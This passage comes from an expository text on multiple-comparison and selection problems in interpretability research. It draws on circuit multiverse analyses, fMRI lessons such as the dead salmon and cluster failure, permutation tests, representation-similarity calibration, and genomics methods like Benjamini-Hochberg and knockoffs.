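One conflict doesn't show how common conflicts are. Brain-imaging researchers have measured this by giving the same data to 70 teams, but simulating the teams takes less work. In a *multiverse analysis*, which Steegen, Gelman and two colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016, a researcher lists every defensible option at each step, runs all the combinations and reports how the conclusions are distributed. The minP method described earlier also runs every version, but it does so to correct a p-value, and a multiverse analysis doesn't need one.

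Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a multiverse analysis of the name task in GPT-2 small because of a legal concern. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and circuits are an obvious candidate for that documentation. But an audit is of little use if a second competent analyst with the same software would file an incompatible one.

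Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance. The grid had seven scoring methods and seven ways of cutting edges. Five of the ways of cutting edges use a corrupted prompt, and he combined each of these with four kinds of corruption. With the other two, that made 22 variants. He also varied the prompt format (two options), random sample of prompts (five), evaluation metric (four) and threshold (three), for a total of 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications. One scoring method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840.

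Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a claim that named the part of the network where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). There are nine possible claims. If n_c specifications give claim c, out of N in total, the share of pairs that disagree is

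F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

F was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, from 28.5%. Mahale proposed that a claim should be filed only if enough specifications support it, and the most lenient threshold he considered was 80%. Only the vaguest version of the claims, which had two possible values, came close, at 73%.

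Fixing one choice for everyone would not have eliminated the disagreement. With a single evaluation metric, the most influential choice, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed, and with a single way of cutting edges, 70.1% disagreed. Using the same sample of prompts made almost no difference. This is consistent with the bootstrap results because the claims are so coarse that a circuit can lose many of its edges without changing the claim drawn from it.

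### How circuit size distorts the comparison

The selected circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges, and many of the headline figures depend on this range. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, as measured by the Jaccard index. But a 10-edge circuit can share at most 0.1% with a 10,000-edge circuit by this measure, even if the larger one contains all of it. According to Mahale's counts, about 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, which limits their overlap to 4%. The low median is therefore due almost entirely to differences in size, and most pairs of more similar size must have shared more than 4%.

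Circuit size also explains much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which, given the counts, can only be "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 87% of the specifications behind that claim, while the rival claim comes from sparse circuits. A small circuit near the output could lie entirely inside a much larger one, and the pair would still count as a contradiction.

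Mahale was aware of the problem and reports the results by circuit size, using random circuits of the same sizes as a null model. Among circuits of equal size, pairs of discovered circuits disagreed less often than pairs of random ones, 27.5% against 42.3%. Pooling all sizes reverses the order, with 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones, which would suggest, if size were ignored, that the search produced less consistent circuits than random selection.

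| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Discovered pairs that disagree | Random pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so they all give the same claim. This agreement is an artifact of the program that writes the claims, but it lowers the pooled figure for random circuits. It also explains why the advantage of discovered circuits at fixed size comes entirely from circuits of up to 200 edges, since random circuits agree more from 500 to 2,000 edges.

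The 27.5% figure also combines circuits of different sizes. About 40% of the equal-sized pairs have 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and these never disagree. Among pairs with up to 2,000 edges, about 45% disagree, compared with 70% for random circuits. So the search does find some structure, but two analysts who chose the same small size would still make different claims nearly half the time. If the claim names only the layers, not the size, 27.1% of all equal-sized pairs disagree.

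The evidence is also limited to one small model and one task, and when the paper appeared Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m. The threshold discarded 52.3% of the specifications, including 0.3% of those evaluated by *comprehensiveness*, which normally measures the damage from removing the circuit, and 77.9% of those evaluated by *sufficiency*, which normally measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, half of the surviving circuits come from comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics. Mahale also wrote the program that generates the claims. Other boundaries between size classes gave 70% to 77% disagreement, so the result doesn't depend on exactly where he drew them, but a researcher could describe circuits by something more meaningful than layer and size.

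Some of the specifications may also not be defensible. Each option appears in published software, but many of the combinations may not, and average accuracy was as low as 51% for the smallest circuits. If a circuit counts as correct when it prefers the right name over the other, as is usual for this task, 51% is about chance. Few researchers would publish such a circuit as an explanation.

### Different edges, same computation

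Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each model read five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target next. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each model on each of these five word sets, which gave 75 circuits.

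Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, which suggested that they were specialised. In Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, and the difference was small but statistically reliable in every model. To test for specialisation, the team took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. Specialised edges should mainly help with the words on which ACDC had found them. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on those words and by 73 on the others.

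Two further tests supported the same conclusion. In models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost when only edges found in all five were kept. The team also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, and in these models the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. To check that the method could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from memory after another. Extra edges from circuits for one rule did not help with the other.

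The team also found that a lenient evaluation can hide missing edges. Some researchers keep all outgoing connections of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

These results are good evidence that circuits with different edges don't necessarily use different mechanisms, although the copying task was unlikely to need a separate mechanism for rare words. The team got similar results with a gradient method, neighbouring thresholds and other ways of cutting edges. But these checks tested whether circuits for different words were interchangeable, not whether circuits found under different settings were.

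Mahale saw the objection coming. If his circuits were interchangeable, the claims might differ while the mechanism stayed the same. He therefore compared which prompts each pair of circuits got right, using *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits agree when both are right or both are wrong. The observed agreement was 60.3%, only slightly more than expected by chance if their errors were unrelated (kappa = 0.015). Mahale concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

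This shows that the circuits make different mistakes, which matters to anyone who relies on one of them for a particular prompt, but it does not show that they work by different mechanisms. Two circuits with accuracy a would agree by chance at a rate of a² + (1 − a)². In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues had average circuit accuracies of 88% to 96%, which gives chance agreement of 79% to 92%. Their circuits actually agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, so kappa would probably be close to zero here too, even though the swaps and the transfer tests suggest that the circuits share a mechanism. When a circuit is nearly always right, its few errors may depend on small disturbances from the edges that the researcher cut.

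Kappa is no more informative when circuits have low accuracy. A circuit that is right 51% of the time produces mostly noise, so two such circuits will make unrelated errors even if they share a few genuine edges. Mahale used attribution patching and related gradient methods. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used one of these methods to find circuits the same size as their ACDC circuits, accuracy was between 2% and 15% in the four larger models, compared with at least 88% for ACDC. Small circuits found with such methods may therefore disagree simply because they are inaccurate.

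So kappa doesn't resolve the objection, and the two studies are compatible. A search on the copying task with fixed settings returns different parts of what seems to be one mechanism, but changing the settings may produce circuits that do different jobs, as happened in the compiled transformer with zeros and resampled values. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from circuits that do different jobs, researchers could run the transfer tests on only the accurate circuits from the multiverse, matched for size.

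### Testing a circuit against random ones

Instead of comparing circuits with each other, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether individual published circuits have the properties that people expect of a circuit. Three of their tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to have the higher score. The test allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
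- **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to those of the whole model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should make a noticeable difference.

The third test needs a null model for an edge that makes no difference. Shi and colleagues added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this up to 10,000 times. Removing an edge of the real circuit should change the score more than 90% of these random removals did, and the test declares the edge unnecessary if it falls significantly short of that. Since they tested many edges, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes it harder to declare any edge unnecessary and so favours the circuit.

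| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into tiny transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence), small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation), small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

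The two circuits from an ordinary language model failed every test. Removing about 20% of the edges in the name circuit, or 50% of those in the year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. This seems a fair criticism of how the circuits were drawn, but the equivalence test is an odd measure of quality. A circuit that always scores slightly worse than the model fails it, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. For the first two tests, passing only means that the data did not show a difference, so a small sample makes it easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how often the tests miss a real difference.

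The published circuits did well on two more lenient tests, which compare each circuit with 100 random circuits built by adding random paths from input to output until they reach a chosen size. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network.

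Outperforming a random circuit that contains nine-tenths of the network's edges is easier than it sounds. If a task depends on 50 edges and a random circuit keeps each edge independently with probability 0.9, the chance that it keeps all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Nearly every random circuit will therefore lack at least one edge that the task needs. Passing this test shows that the circuit contains edges that matter together, but many other circuits could also pass.

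As with the partitions, a discovered circuit is the result of a search, but Shi and colleagues, Mahale, and Bayat Makou and colleagues all drew their random circuits without one. A more demanding test would be to run the whole discovery procedure on a network with random weights and compare its best circuits with those from the trained network. Casper's objection to *Zoom In* is a reason to expect some high scores from the random network, since deleting the right weights can be enough to make a network perform a task.

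## Corrections from neuroscience for searches over many places

Brain-imaging researchers have a standard way to compare the best result of a search with the best results of searches where there was nothing to find. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the head into tens of thousands of small boxes, called *voxels*, and tracks activity in each through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers need the comparison because they usually test every voxel to find the part of the brain that responds to something, much as an interpretability researcher might test every latent in an SAE.

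### A dead salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues described scanning the dead salmon mentioned earlier while they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a change in signal during the photographs, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. None passed when the team controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, even at 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05.

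About eight of 8,064 voxels should pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance. Sixteen passed, which is not very surprising because neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives come in clumps. The analysis also did not account for noise that persists from one moment to the next, which can make p-values too small. The salmon result shows convincingly that the uncorrected threshold was unsafe, but it does not cleanly measure how many false positives come from multiple testing alone.

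In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that between 60% and 75% of the 2008 fMRI papers in each of five journals had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had. Papers without a correction often used a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size instead. Simulations by Vul and colleagues suggested that one such rule, p < 0.005 with at least ten voxels, would produce false positives in pure noise almost every time.

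### Choosing a region and measuring it with the same data

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not stop a researcher from overestimating the effects she finds. The overestimate usually comes from using the same data to select a region and to measure its effect, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009).

Kriegeskorte and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected the voxels where A most clearly exceeded D, then compared A with B in the same data and found a difference significant at p < 0.01, although the true difference was zero. The selection had favoured voxels where noise raised the signal in A, and the same noise made A look larger than B. The difference disappeared when they selected the region with independent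 data.

Vul and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2009 of studies that linked brain activity to emotion and personality. If a researcher picks the voxels that correlate best with a personality trait and then reports those correlations, they will be too high.

A stricter threshold makes the overestimate worse. Suppose a latent's true correlation with sentiment is 0.2. With 300 sentences and 32,768 latents, a measured correlation has to reach about 0.27 to pass a Bonferroni correction, so this latent can pass only if noise inflates the measured value to at least a third above the true one.

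Double dipping can also happen without an obvious search. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in the firing of a group of neurons, and then split the neurons by their initial activity. The quiet neurons seem to have become more active and the active ones less active. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because some of the quiet neurons were only quiet by chance at first. Sorting latents by their activation before fine-tuning and then looking for changes would carry the same risk.

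### Faulty software and disagreeing teams

A correction can be wrong. Many fMRI studies test clusters of voxels rather than single ones, and the software estimates how large a cluster could arise from noise alone. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked these estimates on scans of people who were resting. They ran about three million analyses that compared random groups and treated the scans as though the people had been doing a task. Any significant difference between groups was a false positive, and a correct method should have given false positives in 5% of the analyses.

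The three main software packages had false positive rates below 5% when they tested single voxels, but far higher rates when they tested clusters, up to 70% in the worst cases. The packages assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance in a particular way, and real scans did not fit that assumption. A permutation test, which does not need the assumption, generally stayed close to 5%.

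The paper originally said that its results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies. In an erratum, Eklund and colleagues changed this to "a number of fMRI studies" and said that the main effect would be on weakly significant results. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the false-positive rates also depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans. The paper had left this setting at its default, so its own estimates depended on an analysis choice that could have been made differently. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) responded to this and other criticism with further tests in *Cluster failure revisited*.

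Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much experts' analysis choices affect their results. They gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes the dataset. Each team tested nine hypotheses about whether activity in particular brain regions was significant. According to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, every team used a different sequence of processing steps.

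*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary hostile to much of brain imaging, reports that the share of the 70 teams answering yes ranged from 5.7% (4 teams) to 84.3% (59 teams), depending on the hypothesis. Two teams picked at random would disagree about 11% of the time on the hypothesis with the fewest yes answers and 27% on the one with the most. The rate would be higher for hypotheses that split the teams more evenly, up to about 50%. A later project collected 38 analyses of the same data from fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports that at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

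### From Bonferroni to the best shuffled score

The Bonferroni threshold for M candidates is α/M, where α is the error rate the researcher will accept for the whole search. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. If no candidate has a real effect, then

family-wise error rate ≤ M × α/M = α

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below α however the tests depend on one another. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* puts the number of voxels in a typical scan at about 50,000, which gives a threshold of one in a million per voxel for α = 0.05.

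Bonferroni is too strict when tests overlap. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, made up of 100 copies each of ten different latents. Bonferroni requires a score about 3.9 standard deviations above the null average, while ten independent tests would require about 2.6. A researcher who doesn't know about the copies will miss real effects that score between the two.

A permutation test on the maximum avoids this. To look for a sentiment latent, a researcher would:

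1. Correlate every latent with the sentiment labels and record the highest correlation.
2. Shuffle the labels among the reviews and leave the activations alone.
3. Repeat the entire search with the shuffled labels and record the highest correlation again.
4. Do this 999 times.
5. Compute the p-value from the real maximum and the 999 shuffled ones, with the simulation formula given earlier.

The researcher can also compare her second-best latent, or any other, with the same list of maxima.

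The test adapts to overlapping latents because shuffling the labels doesn't change how the latents relate to one another. A hundred copies of a latent still give identical scores after every shuffle, so they affect the highest score no more than a single copy would. In the example with ten different latents, the threshold would be about 2.6 standard deviations, without anyone having to find the copies. The test also needs far fewer shuffles than a Bonferroni correction of simulated p-values, because every latent is compared with the same list of maximum scores.

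The maximum-statistic permutation test works less well when candidates have very different null distributions. If an SAE has thousands of latents that each fire on a single sentence, at least one of them will probably have a very high correlation by chance in almost every shuffle, so an ordinary latent with a real correlation of 0.4 will look unremarkable. Converting each latent's score to its own p-value before picking the best, as in the minP method, largely solves this.

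The researcher also has to shuffle labels among whole reviews rather than among tokens. Tokens from one review share a topic and a writer, so shuffling labels among them would destroy more than the link to sentiment and make the null scores too low. If several reviews concern the same film, she should consider shuffling within or between films instead.

### The best match between two models

The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that different networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one processes images and another text. Researchers test this by giving a vision model pictures and a language model the matching captions, then comparing their activations. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the maximum score.

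Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this procedure favours large models in two ways. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score. Wider models, which have more dimensions in each layer, also get higher scores from individual pairs on many measures. One is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities among all inputs in one layer with those in another. In simulations with unrelated representations, CKA approached 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the dimensions far outnumbered the inputs.

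Another measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, has hardly any of this bias. For each input i, it finds the k closest other inputs in each model and calculates the share that the two models have in common:

mKNN = average over inputs of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

For unrelated representations of n inputs, the expected value is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%.

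Gröger and colleagues corrected for both depth and width with the permutation test on the maximum. They shuffled which caption went with which picture, using the same shuffle in every layer, and recorded the best score over all pairs of layers. From the real and shuffled maxima together they took the 95th percentile, τ, and converted the observed maximum T to

calibrated score = (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ

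For example, if two pairs of models both have a raw score of 0.6, but the threshold is 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other, their calibrated scores are 0.5 and 0.2. In a simulation with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, the raw maximum rose with depth, but the calibrated maximum did not. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best did not remove the bias, because the selection came after the correction.

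They then applied the method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision model. A high value means more capable language models match vision models better.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, linear | 0.86 | 0.45 |
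| CKA, corrected for width by formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend largely disappeared for the global measures, though a correlation of 0.45 remained, and it survived for the local ones. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. The version of CKA that already corrects for width had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration and none afterwards, which suggests that choosing the best layers accounted for much of the trend that remained after correcting for width.

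In a September follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accepted the calibration but disputed the conclusion. They pointed out that the local measures compare which inputs are related, while the global ones compare numerical distances or similarities. To separate the scale of a measure from the kind of comparison it makes, they linked all 1,024 inputs in each model into a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of 1,023 links with the smallest total length that connects them all. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This global measure also tended to rise with capability after calibration. When they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models, the trend weakened for both the local and the global measure.

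The second result supports their view that models agree on relations more than on distances. But a spanning tree also reflects much local structure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At least 512 of the 1,023 links are of this kind. The tree measure had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours across the 204 combinations, and some of that agreement follows from how the tree is constructed. Comparing only the links that join distant groups would be more convincing.

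### Copying heads in Gemma 4 31B

The same kind of test can cover an analyst's own options. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) studied 192 attention heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. He scored each head on how strongly it attends to earlier copies of the current word in 95 English sentences, and 38 heads scored at least 1.5 times the average. He then trained a small interface that let the frozen layers do four non-language tasks, such as copying bit strings and adding binary numbers, and ablated each head in turn. Four of the 38 heads were also among the two most important heads for at least one task.

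If the two rankings were unrelated, the probability that four given heads would all be in the top 38 is

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) = 0.0013

Bektursun could also have chosen a different attention score or cut-off, so he shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times and counted how often the four heads would have passed under at least one of several such choices.

| Options allowed | p-value |
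|---|---|
| Copying score, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three attention scores, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Copying score, best of three cut-offs (30, 38 or 50) | 0.0037 |
| Best of three scores and three cut-offs | 0.0133 |

Counting these options made the p-value ten times larger, but it stayed below 0.05. The second row is puzzling because a free choice among three scores should give a value nearer 0.004, and the paper does not explain the difference.

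A more serious problem is that five heads were among the two most important for some task, but the shuffles kept the four successful ones fixed and left out the fifth, which ranked 114th for copying. This is a form of double dipping. Bektursun reports that the probability of at least four of the five being in the top 38 is 0.006, but he did not repeat the search over options with all five. The probability that at least four of five random heads are in the top 50, the most lenient cut-off, is about 0.017, and a free choice among three scores could raise this to about 0.05. The test also doesn't account for five other attention scores that he had computed, or for the choice of layers and tasks. The evidence for a link is therefore borderline.

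He also tested one of the four heads on a new task, in which an agent built on a frozen Gemma layer moved cubes in a simulation. Ablating this head reduced the agent's success rate from 63% to 10%, while ablating a head with a low copying score reduced it to 47%. In five retrained agents, ablating the first head again caused the larger drop, by an average factor of 1.8. However, three of the other 31 heads in its layer mattered more. Within that layer, ablating heads with higher copying scores tended to do less damage, as Bektursun acknowledges. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that this head matters than that copying scores identify important heads.

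### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

The standard cluster methods from neuroscience depend on voxels having neighbours, but the order of neurons within a network layer is arbitrary, so a run of adjacent active neurons means nothing. The permutation test is easier to apply to networks because it doesn't require knowing which candidates are related.

Scanning people is expensive, but a researcher can run a network on as many prompts as she can afford. With a million sentences instead of 300, a correlation of about 0.005 would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents, although such a latent would account for only about 0.002% of the variation in sentiment. Because such small effects can pass a correction in large samples, the size of the effect matters more than whether it passes. In the study by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 combinations of models were significant under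 both the local and the global measures, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. Only the calibrated scores showed a difference between the two kinds of measure.

However, a researcher could use a million prompts to establish a result very precisely for Gemma 4 31B and still not know whether it holds for any other model. Similarly, the 204 combinations involve only 12 language models from three families, so they are far from 204 independent tests of whether similarity grows with capability.

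Researchers can also make better null models for networks than for brains, because they can copy a network and randomise or ablate any part of it. Eklund and colleagues had to use resting people as a stand-in for people whose brains did not respond to the task, but resting brains are still active. In Bektursun's cube task, the layer averaged 60% success with its trained weights, although one of three runs collapsed, and 1% with random weights. This difference is much stronger evidence that training matters than the coincidence among the four heads.

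These advantages don't help with choices that a researcher leaves out of the shuffled analysis. For example, Gröger et al. and You et al. used the same pictures and captions, the same number of model combinations and the same correction, but disagreed about what converges because they chose different measures of similarity.

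## Corrections from genomics for thousands of tests

A permutation test on the maximum shows whether the best candidate in a search could be due to chance. Geneticists usually want a list of candidates to follow up, and they can tolerate a few false ones if most are right. They also have a long record of what happens when a field tests many candidates without a strict threshold.

### Candidate genes and genome-wide scans

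Before genome-wide data became cheap, a researcher studying the genetics of depression would pick a gene plausibly connected to it and check whether patients carried a particular variant more often than healthy people. The serotonin transporter gene was a popular choice because many antidepressants act on the protein it encodes. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013, a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 results. Different groups had tested almost 200 genes, and few of the groups agreed with each other.

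Pooling the studies gave mixed results. Meta-analyses of 26 genes gave a significant result for seven, when chance alone would produce about one. But the review lists five meta-analyses of a single variant of the serotonin transporter gene, and only three were significant. The largest of the five combined 39 studies with 6,836 patients and found 9% higher odds of depression (p = 0.007).

*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) retested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression, using a preregistered analysis plan and samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a set, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain this, so the earlier findings were probably false positives. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* points out that studies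 of how candidate genes interact with the environment often had modest samples and flexible analyses, with several outcomes to choose from.

A genome-wide association study tests common variants across the whole genome instead of a few chosen genes. By convention, a variant counts as a finding only if its p-value is below 5 in 100 million, which is the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests. Many studies test several million variants, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests amount to roughly a million independent ones. Geneticists also look for the same association in a second sample before they trust it. Large studies have found dozens to hundreds of places in the genome associated with depression, each with a very small effect.

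To have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, a study needs about five times as many people at the genome-wide threshold as at 0.05. Based on the figures in *The Genetics of Major Depression*, detecting the serotonin transporter effect would take 9,575 patients at 0.05, and therefore about 48,000 at the genome-wide threshold.

The threshold is the same whether or not a team reports the other variants it looked at, so it protects against unreported searches of the genome, though not against unreported choices of outcome. Interpretability has no comparable constant, because the number of candidates in a network depends on the unit the researcher chooses, and every new SAE has new latents. Researchers who share a public SAE could still agree on a threshold for it. For one layer of Pythia-70m with 32,768 latents, the threshold would be about 1.5 in a million for each concept they look for.

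### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni is a harsh rule for a researcher who wants a list. The usual alternative, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate instead. With m tests and a target rate q, she would:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with q × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and keep that candidate and every one before it.

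Here is the procedure for ten p-values with q = 0.05. Bonferroni compares all of them with 0.005.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Keep | Reject |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Keep | Reject |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | Reject | Reject |
| 6 to 10 | Above 0.2 | 0.030 to 0.050 | Reject | Reject |

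The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps four candidates and Bonferroni keeps two. If the third p-value had been 0.017, above its own threshold, Benjamini-Hochberg would still have kept it because the fourth p-value meets its threshold.

This works because a researcher who keeps every candidate with a p-value up to t should expect at most m × t false ones. If R candidates pass, the false share is at most about m × t/R. For t = 0.019, this gives 10 × 0.019/4, or 4.75%, which is within the target. For t = 0.028, it gives 10 × 0.028/5, or 5.6%, which is too high. The target applies to the average false share over many repetitions of the study, not to any one list, since the false share in a list of four findings can only be zero or at least a quarter.

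The guarantee also depends on how the tests relate to each other. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) states that it holds if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, when a candidate with no effect has a higher p-value, the other p-values must not tend to be lower. Tests on SAE latents may not meet this condition. In a TopK SAE, for example, only a fixed number of latents can be active at once, so one latent's activity can keep another inactive.

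For tests with any other kind of dependence, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction as the standard remedy. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and only the smallest p-value in the table remains significant, one fewer than with Bonferroni. With 32,768 latents the divisor is about 11.

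A researcher can run both versions and see whether her conclusions change. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) did this for attention heads in video models. The stricter version reduced every count of heads but left both main conclusions intact. The original counts included only heads that passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and also exceeded a minimum effect size, which most heads did not. The paper acknowledges that the final list has no stated error rate after this second filter. If five of 100 findings are false and a researcher keeps only ten, up to half of those ten could be false. A filter on effect size will probably remove more false findings than true ones, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't guarantee this.

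### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells often group the cells by the activity of thousands of genes, hoping that the groups are cell types, and then test each gene for a difference between the groups. If they use the same data for both steps, the p-values can be far too small.

Suppose that 100 cells are all of one type and that the activity of one gene varies among them according to a normal distribution. A clustering algorithm splits the cells at the median activity. The average activity in the two halves then differs by 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test gives a t of about 13. The p-value would pass a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 genes or far more. But the t-test is invalid here because it assumes that the groups were chosen without using the gene's activity, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't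 fix that.

Setting aside half of the cells doesn't solve the problem, because the biologist has to use the held-out cells' gene activity to assign them to groups. She can instead split the data within each cell. Sequencing gives a count of molecules for every gene in every cell. She assigns each molecule to one of two tables by coin toss, forms the clusters from the first table and tests the genes in the second. If a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, its two parts are independent Poisson counts, each with mean λ/2, so chance variation in the first table has no effect on the second.

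This *thinning* leaves each step with only half of the molecules. Real counts also tend to vary more than Poisson counts would. When they do, the two parts are no longer independent, and the problem partly returns unless she models the extra variation.

A researcher who clusters neurons has an easier task than a biologist who clusters cells. Sequencing destroys a cell, so the biologist can't measure it again, but the researcher can run the same neurons on new prompts. She can form the groups on one set of prompts and test them on another. This would not help with the groups that Hod and colleagues formed from correlated activity, because the same correlations would appear on new images. If she instead clusters sentences by their activations and then looks for latents that differ between the clusters, she has the same problem as the biologist, because running a sentence again gives the same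 activations.

### How knockoffs work

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a valid p-value for every candidate. These are hard to compute when thousands of candidates overlap and a researcher wants to know which of them add something beyond the rest. *Knockoffs*, which the statisticians Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, control the false discovery rate without p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has no connection of its own with the outcome. To find latents related to sentiment, a researcher would:

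1. Build a knockoff for every latent without using the sentiment labels. The knockoffs have to imitate the latents so well that swapping any latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts sentiment from all the latents and all the knockoffs together.
3. Compute W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff| for each latent.
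4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) is at most q, and keep the latents with W ≥ t.

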